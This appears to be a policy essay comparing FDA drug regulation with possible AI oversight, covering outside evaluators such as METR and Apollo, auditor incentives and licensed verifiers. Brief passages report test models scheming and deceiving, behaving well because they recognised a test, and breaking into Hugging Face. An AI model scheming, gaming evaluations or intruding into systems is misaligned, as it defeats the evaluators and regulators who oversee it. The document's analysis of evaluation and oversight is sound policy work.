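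2. With its application, it hands over the records of each patient in a standard electronic format.
3. FDA statisticians reproduce the main result, then change the assumptions to see whether it survives.
4. FDA doctors read the files of patients who died or had serious side effects.
5. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and compare the data with the original medical records.

The third step can change a conclusion. In an invented trial, 200 patients take a drug and 200 take a placebo. In the drug group, 80 patients recover and 40 drop out. In the placebo group, 60 recover and 10 drop out. A company that counts only the patients who finished would report recovery rates of 50 and 32 per cent, an advantage of 18 points. If the statistician counts everyone who dropped out as a failure, the rates are 40 and 30 per cent and the advantage is 10 points. An agency that had only the company's summary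 might never have learned that the advantage depended on how dropouts were counted.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, about half, and nearly all of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded.

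The FDA's review of drugs is the best evidence in any of these industries that a public body can avoid deferring to much richer firms. McCarty's model assumes that the agency can learn only from the firm's efforts. The FDA does learn from them, but it obtains the raw data and has the staff to interpret them itself. It also has unusual leverage, because a company cannot sell a drug until the agency is satisfied.

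Industry funding does not guarantee this kind of checking. Of the six regulators in Demasi's comparison, only the American and Japanese ones routinely received data on individual patients. The others relied mainly on companies' summaries, though the European Medicines Agency began a pilot project with raw data in 2022.

An AI regulator could do something similar without much computing power. It could require the full transcripts of the developer's own tests and have its staff regrade a sample, instead of rerunning every evaluation. That would catch generous scoring and missing results, but it would not reveal a danger that the developer never tested for. The FDA has the same weakness when a company chooses a comparison that flatters its drug or stops a trial too soon.

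The agency's leaders can also overrule its analysts. In November 2020 none of the 11 members of an advisory committee accepted the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that it worked, and the FDA's statisticians opposed approval. The FDA approved it the following June, reasoning that it removed a protein from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. As with Silicon Valley Bank, the staff had found the problem, and more staff would not have changed the decision.

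### Where drug reviewers go next

Reviewers who can critically assess a clinical trial are also useful to the companies that run trials. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) looked into the careers of 55 doctors who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood disorders at the FDA between 2001 and 2010. They found that 27 were still at the agency and 26 had left, and they could not trace the other two. Of the 26 known to have left, 15 went on to work for or advise drug companies.

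That is 27 per cent of all the reviewers, close to the 31 per cent of SEC trial lawyers who later joined private law firms. The study is small and covers only one field, and cancer specialists may get more job offers than most. It also did not compare the reviewers' decisions, so it cannot show whether those who left had been more lenient with companies. Researchers could test this with public data, since the FDA publishes many of its reviews with the reviewers' names.

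Congress has tried to help the FDA keep its scientists. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets the agency pay them above the normal federal scale, up to the president's salary of $400,000. Few earn close to that, but the limit is about twice the one for engineers at the American AI testing centre.

### Factories without inspectors

The FDA also has to check that factories make drugs properly, and it has struggled to do so for years. It carried out 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in fiscal 2023, according to a GAO report summarised by RAPS. That was about 600, or 36 per cent, fewer than in 2019. The FDA blamed "reduced investigator capacity".

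| Date | Vacant posts for drug investigators |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 25 |
| Fiscal 2022 | 55 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 73 |
| Fiscal 2024 (partial data) | 51 |

Eight inspections a year by each of the 73 missing investigators would have nearly closed the gap. But the FDA also had many new investigators, who work more slowly and need long training before they can inspect a foreign plant alone. The pandemic stopped most foreign inspections in 2020, but GAO pointed out that their number had been falling since 2016. More than half the manufacturers that supply the American market are abroad, many of them in India and China.

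The missed inspections created a backlog of factories that the FDA had never visited or had not visited for five years. The FDA is supposed to treat these factories as mandatory inspections, and GAO's *Drug Safety* warns that clearing the backlog takes investigators away from other urgent work. In 2024 the Associated Press counted about 2,000 factories that the FDA had not inspected since before the pandemic, roughly two in five of those registered.

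Foreign inspections have also tended to be weaker. The FDA usually announced them up to 12 weeks ahead, which gave a factory time to hide or fix problems, while domestic inspections were almost always a surprise. Investigators abroad often relied on translators supplied by the factory, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The FDA has since tried unannounced visits and independent translators.

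In 2023 contaminated eye drops from a factory in India infected at least 81 Americans. Four died and 14 lost some of their sight. The FDA had never inspected the factory before the outbreak. It had not reviewed the product either, because eye drops of that kind need no individual approval.

Fees don't fully explain the difference between application reviews and factory inspections. Makers of generic drugs have paid annual fees for their factories since 2012, but inspector vacancies grew anyway. Significant vacancies remained among investigators of foreign plants in February 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* (2025). The larger difference may be that a company wants its application reviewed, has paid for the review and knows when it should hear back, while nobody at an existing factory complains when the inspector fails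 to come.

A similar imbalance could easily develop in AI. Developers will press regulators for quick decisions about new models, and far fewer people will ask them to re-examine models already in use.

### Job cuts and the next agreement

On April 1, 2025, the Trump administration began cutting about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, nearly a fifth of the total. It said the cuts would spare reviewers and inspectors, but they removed many of their support staff, including people who booked inspectors' travel or managed the fees. The agency later asked some of them to return. The drug centre also had several directors within a year.

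The fee law offers some protection against deeper cuts. The FDA loses the right to collect or spend fees if Congress's funding for the agency, or the amount of it the agency spends on drug review, falls below a set floor. A government trying to save $100 million could therefore lose much more in fees. The floor protects total funding better than particular jobs, as events in 2025 showed.

The present law expires on September 30, 2027, and a new agreement would cover fiscal 2028 to 2032, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Agency and industry negotiators drafted the agreement over 127 sessions, as Orelli's *BIO 2026* (2026) reports. Consumer groups could hear about the agreement and comment on it, but did not help write it. At their sixth consultation meeting, in April 2026, they raised concerns about transparency and asked for independent researchers to have access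 to data, according to FDA minutes (2026).

The negotiations also covered matters that had little to do with drug review. The administration had wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that run a drug's first human tests abroad. BioCentury (2026) reported in April that the industry appeared to have turned this into a $2 million discount for companies that run them at home. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is at least evidence that the industry acted effectively, though it is far from clear that the original penalty served the public.

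Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls the result the first deal in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it, with less hiring. One proposed change would let the FDA extend a review deadline once, at its own discretion (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026)). This could relieve the pressure that Carpenter and colleagues blame for hasty approvals. If the agency uses these extensions often, researchers will also have a new way to test that theory, by comparing drugs that got extra time with similar ones that did not.

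Congress still has to pass the law. An FDA official said in November that the midterm elections would probably not affect its renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. If Congress missed the deadline, the agency could no longer collect the fees that pay many of its reviewers. The EU's fee on online platforms does not expire this way. An expiry date lets legislators correct mistakes, but it also means the FDA must reach an agreement with the industry every five years while its own payroll is at stake.

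### Reference figures

| Measure | FDA drug regulation |
|---|---|
| Annual budget | A little over $2 billion for human drugs; about $7 billion for the whole agency |
| Technical staff | No separate figure; more than 5,000 staff of all kinds in the drug centre before the 2025 cuts |
| Top technical pay | Up to $400,000 by law; most scientists earn far less |
| Power to compel | No sale without approval; patient-level trial data; factory inspections; label changes |
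| Who pays | Companies, about two-thirds; taxpayers, the rest |
| Legal status | Permanent agency; prescription drug fee law expires September 30, 2027 |

### Whether AI could have an approval regulator

Several AI researchers and executives have called for an "FDA for AI", which would have to approve the most advanced models before release. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and bases its licence at least partly on the results. They think this system would fit frontier AI badly if applied simply, for four main reasons.

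It is hard to define the product that an AI regulator would approve. A pill has the same ingredients in every box, but a developer may update a model every few weeks, and customers connect it to new tools or train it further. Requiring approval for every change would create more applications than the regulator could review, but requiring it for none could let an approved model become one that was never examined. The FDA already faces a small version of this problem with medical devices that use AI, and lets makers have certain future changes approved in advance.

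The harms of AI are also much less certain than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know roughly which harms to look for, and a trial lets them estimate how often each occurs. There is no agreed list of the worst outcomes AI could cause, let alone a probability for each. An AI regulator could demand experiments, but it would not know which results should lead to a refusal.

A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, while an AI system can harm people who never used it, and the damage can spread. Unlike a drug in a laboratory, an AI system can also harm the public before anyone applies for approval. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so a regulator that acted only at the point of sale would have been too late. Approval might therefore have to begin before training or internal use.

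A drug application has one sponsor who answers for the evidence, whereas many parties share responsibility for an AI system. One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third sell the service.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. They expect governments to learn from lighter rules and better evaluation methods, after which a licence could rest on firmer evidence. The FDA's history supports some patience, since 24 years passed between the law on drug safety and the law on effectiveness, but AI regulators may not have that long.

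Funding the regulator would be easier than hiring people able to judge the applications and agreeing on what counts as a passing result. If developers submitted 40 models a year and paid the 2025 drug fee of $4.3 million for each, the regulator would collect $172 million, about 17 times the American testing centre's allocation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned enough to pay one such fee roughly every half-hour.

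## Outside evaluators as a substitute for government staff

Governments that struggle to hire engineers could leave testing to outside evaluators. These are private or non-profit bodies, separate from both developers and governments, that test AI models or audit safety practices. Civil service pay scales and nationality rules do not apply to them, and one evaluator can serve several governments. An agency that relied on them might need a dozen specialists instead of a hundred.

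There are three main ways to arrange this, and they give the developer very different amounts of control:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer invites an evaluator | Developer | Developer, donors or both | Developer |
| A regulator hires an evaluator | Regulator | Regulator, from taxes or industry fees | Regulator |
| The government licenses private verifiers | Developer, from the licensed ones | Developer | Developer, by switching; government, by revoking the licence |

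### Evaluators that developers invite

Most outside testing of frontier models happens because a developer agreed to it. The best-known evaluator is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do on long tasks and whether they could escape human control. Apollo Research, in London, tests models for deception. Both are small, with roughly 30 staff at METR and about 20 at Apollo in 2025.

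METR takes no fee from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the British AI Security Institute. The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, announced $17 million for it in 2024. Developers do give METR free use of their models, which would otherwise be a large expense. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers outside testers money or credits that never depend on the result, and that it reviews what they plan to publish.

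Tests before a release are usually short. For Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access. It ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. This comes close to deference to the company. METR at least had access to the model, whereas Anthropic had left the British institute out of its testing.

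METR's tests of a model may cover less than readers assume. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) says it did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds, or whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning roughly whether it pursues the goals its developers intended.

Apollo's work shows that the usefulness of an outside evaluation depends on how much time the evaluator has and how the developer responds. In May 2025 Anthropic published Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had schemed and deceived too often in tests. Anthropic released a later version. In February 2026 Apollo had only a few days with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal assessment. The model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not think its good behaviour proved much.

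Evaluators' access improved in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, and none of them had the right to approve the final report. But each could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had dropped out. METR also admitted that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its conclusions.

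### What METR could check inside Anthropic

In its most thorough examination of a single developer, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speed matters because faster research leaves less time to test each model and fix its problems. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

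METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It calculated the rate from a combined index of benchmark scores:

| Calculation | Improvement compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
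| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR could not tell why the last figure was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Nobody could test that directly, because nobody could observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

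METR could, however, compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A regulator who read only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

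In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not require Anthropic to act on that view.

The public can check much less than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. A regulator with a legal right to the unredacted version could examine METR's reasoning without revealing the information to competitors.

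Six METR staff now work inside Anthropic with company laptops and about the same access as its own risk team. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can demand redactions in set categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. This right to redact is narrower than the one Anthropic had in the assessment, where it could remove any non-public information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

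Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the strongest, because it would apply even if METR were honest and skilled. Bank examiners do not need the bank's permission to stay, so the arrangement is closer to the SEC's programme for investment banks, which the banks could leave.

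The objection about social ties is harder to assess. METR has published criticism that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. The review shows some independence, but it doesn't show what METR would do if it risked losing access by publishing a finding.

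### Evaluators have shortages too

To place six people in each of five leading developers, METR would need 30 staff, about as many as it employed in 2025. Those people could not also run pre-release tests or develop new methods. Moving work from a government to an evaluator does not create more specialists, and the two often compete to hire the same people. In the EU, Christoph judges that the pool of independent evaluators able to assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own safety unit.

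Outside evaluators can pay their staff more than government can. METR has advertised technical jobs at salaries of about $250,000 to more than $400,000, above the American federal ceiling of $197,200. The top of that range is close to the $450,000 that Anthropic spends on the average employee's salary and benefits, but METR has no shares to offer. Outside evaluators can therefore reduce the pay problem but not solve it. A government that hires them still pays for those salaries, through a contract instead of its own payroll.

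Computing is a weaker point, because METR uses credits from the companies whose models it tests. A developer could reduce those credits without formally ending the evaluator's access. Evaluators also need money for security, since they hold information that competitors and foreign governments would want. METR (2026) describes two near-misses that year. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data.

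### Who pays the checker

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, once sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

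Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Comparing ratings of the same bond rules out most other explanations, such as a change in the economy or in the kinds of companies that borrowed.

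S&P's ratings rose mainly for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. Issuers that pay for a rating might also give the agency more favorable information, which could justify a higher rating, but that does not easily explain this pattern. The study does not show that the higher ratings were wrong, since it did not test how well they predicted defaults.

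A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat went further, because the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the truth. Gujarat required factories with high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their pollution and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a new system:

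1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians returned to some of the factories and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful only under the new one, so the difference came from the rules rather than from the auditors' skill or character.

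The factories in the new system also cut their pollution, even though the legal limits had not changed. The average reduction was a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. The fixed fee was also higher than the usual price, so some auditors may have started doing measurements that they previously could not afford to do properly. Paying auditors from a central fund would probably have achieved less without the back-checks, since auditors could still have saved time by inventing readings.

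AI evaluation requires more judgement than measuring emissions from a chimney, where a technician can insert a probe and get a number that everyone accepts. Two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 illustrates. Back-checks would catch invented or careless results but would be less useful against an evaluator who consistently chose the more reassuring of two defensible methods. Credit ratings are a closer comparison because they are also matters of judgement, and they moved in the paying customer's favour.

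### Evaluators that regulators hire

An arrangement in which the regulator chooses and pays the evaluator is most like the new system in Gujarat. The EU AI Office comes closest to this, since it can appoint independent experts to examine a model. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. METR is among those that assist it. Developers must admit the experts the office appoints, so an evaluator can keep its access without staying on good terms with the company.

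The AI Office may want to guard against conflicts of interest among its outside evaluators. An evaluator that works for the office while depending on a developer's goodwill has a reason to be lenient in both jobs. The office could require evaluators to disclose all their arrangements with developers, or to avoid examining a company that has recently given them money or credits. However, there are so few qualified evaluators that a strict rule might leave the office with nobody to appoint.

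The American testing centre and Scale AI divided the work in a similar way on their chemistry benchmark, although neither paid the other. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could repeat this in any field, but that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

### Licensed verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a larger role for private bodies. Governments would set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory, they could not win customers by being lenient, because the government would revoke the licence of any that missed its targets. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

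Hadfield and Clark explain how this could work for tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons:

1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
2. A group of experts decides what a testing company must show to get a licence. At first this would be a general principle, such as high confidence that a model does not make such an attack easier.
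3. Each developer chooses a licensed company and pays it to attack the model's safeguards.
4. The experts keep re-examining the testing companies, make the standard more precise, and suspend or revoke licences.

Proponents of government-supervised private regulators argue that they would attract investment and engineers that no government could. A government would also supervise five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. This would reduce its work in an industry with many firms, such as companies that use AI to screen job applicants. But there are only about ten frontier developers, so the government would have nearly as many private regulators to supervise as developers.

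A small market causes another difficulty, which Hadfield and Clark acknowledge. If five testing companies shared ten developers equally, each would have two customers, and losing one would halve its income. To keep its tests strict, a company would have to fear losing its licence more than losing a customer. A government can make the threat of losing a licence credible where it can count failures, such as accidents involving self-driving cars. It cannot wait to count biological attacks, so it would have to rerun the tests and judge the methods itself.

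How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, warns against paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn to behave well when a regulator was watching closely. The regulator would then catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing in better methods. The government could instead pay private regulators by default and withhold the money when they miss something they should have found. This is close to what the back-checks did in Gujarat, and it requires a government that can discover what the regulators missed.

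American states have begun to pass laws on outside checks, but none has adopted the full proposal. Illinois went furthest in July 2026, when it became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin on January 1, 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026), and the law sets rules on auditors' access and the publication of results, according to BillTrack50. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, but the developer hires the auditor, as factories hired their own auditors under Gujarat's old system.

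California passed SB 813 in September 2026. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must begin selecting "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). These organizations must report to the agency and the legislature every year. The official summary includes no requirement that developers use them. An early draft gave developers an incentive to get their models certified. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Legislators removed that provision, along with one that would have let the state charge the organizations fees.

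Removing the legal presumption was probably wise while nobody knows how reliable the verifiers will be. Under the presumption, a lenient certificate would have been very valuable to a developer and could have left an injured person worse off than if the developer had no certificate. But developers may see little reason to take part now that the presumption is gone.

Other states are considering similar schemes. Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* would have the attorney general license verifiers, and a Minnesota bill would create a licence and an advisory council. The Virginia General Assembly asked a commission to report by November 2026 on whether to set up a framework and whether licensing would be feasible.

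### What the government still has to do

Outside evaluators can do much of the testing, but someone with public authority has to decide what counts as a pass. If METR and a developer disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, neither can settle the question on the public's behalf. A government that lets the evaluator write the standard also lets the evaluator decide how much risk the public should accept.

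The regulator also has to check the evaluators, because without staff who can repeat a test, it would have no good way to tell a careful evaluator from a careless one. Checking takes fewer people than doing all the tests. In the earlier example of ten developers, retesting one model in four would take about eight staff evaluators instead of 33. The American testing centre could probably afford eight, although it would need others to write standards and protect its systems.

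Hadfield and Clark give two examples of governments that neglected this work. Before the 2008 crisis, no public body formally supervised the credit rating agencies, and the law largely shielded them from liability for their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to properly oversee the Boeing employees it relied on for much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

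Finally, the government has to act on what it learns. In a second experiment in Gujarat, run alongside the audit trial and at some of the same factories, Duflo and colleagues more than doubled inspections at randomly chosen factories (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution hardly fell. The regulator mostly punished extreme violations, and it had already been sending inspectors to the factories where it expected such violations. An AI regulator that received excellent reports from METR but never restricted a model would probably achieve just as little.

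### AI tools at regulators

AI might reduce how many people an agency needs, and regulators already use it for some tasks. The SEC has used machine learning for years to decide which filings its staff should read. Scott Bauguess, then a senior SEC economist, said in 2017 that its software was five times better than chance at finding language in investment advisers' filings that might merit referral to the enforcement division.

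Suppose one filing in 100 deserves a referral. Staff who picked filings at random would have to read about 2,000 to find 20 such cases. With the software, they would read about 400, or four-fifths fewer. But 95 of every 100 flagged filings would still be false alarms that a person had to dismiss, and the 20 real cases would take as many investigators as before. If an agency already had a backlog of investigations, faster detection could even make it longer.

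The FDA introduced a generative AI tool called Elsa in June 2025 to help staff summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and choose factories to inspect. The following month, CNN reported that employees had found it making up studies. Checking every reference reduces the time the tool saves, but without those checks reviewers are deferring to the software.

The British AI Security Institute built Inspect, a program that runs evaluations automatically and can use one AI model to grade another's answers. It released the program for free in 2024, so smaller agencies can use it without building their own. Automation is probably the clearest saving of staff time, because people would otherwise have to run and grade thousands of tests. People still have to choose the tests, and check whether the grading is reliable and whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

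According to Bot Mutiny, METR spent most of its free credits from Anthropic on analysing data during its work at the company, so it was using Anthropic's product to examine Anthropic. Regulators of banks and drug companies have not faced this problem. There is no sign that it distorted METR's results. A regulator that did the same could still repeat part of the analysis with another developer's model, or with an open-weight model on its own computers, which would also keep the developer under examination from learning what the regulator was looking for.

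### Reference figures

| Measure | METR |
|---|---|
| Annual budget | No single-year figure; $17 million from one group of donors, announced in 2024 |
| Staff of all kinds | Roughly 30 in 2025; six placed at Anthropic in October 2026 |
| Top technical pay | More than $400,000 in job adverts, without shares |
| Power to compel | None; developers give access by agreement |
| Who pays | Donors and some public bodies; developers provide free use of their models |
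| Legal status | Private non-profit |
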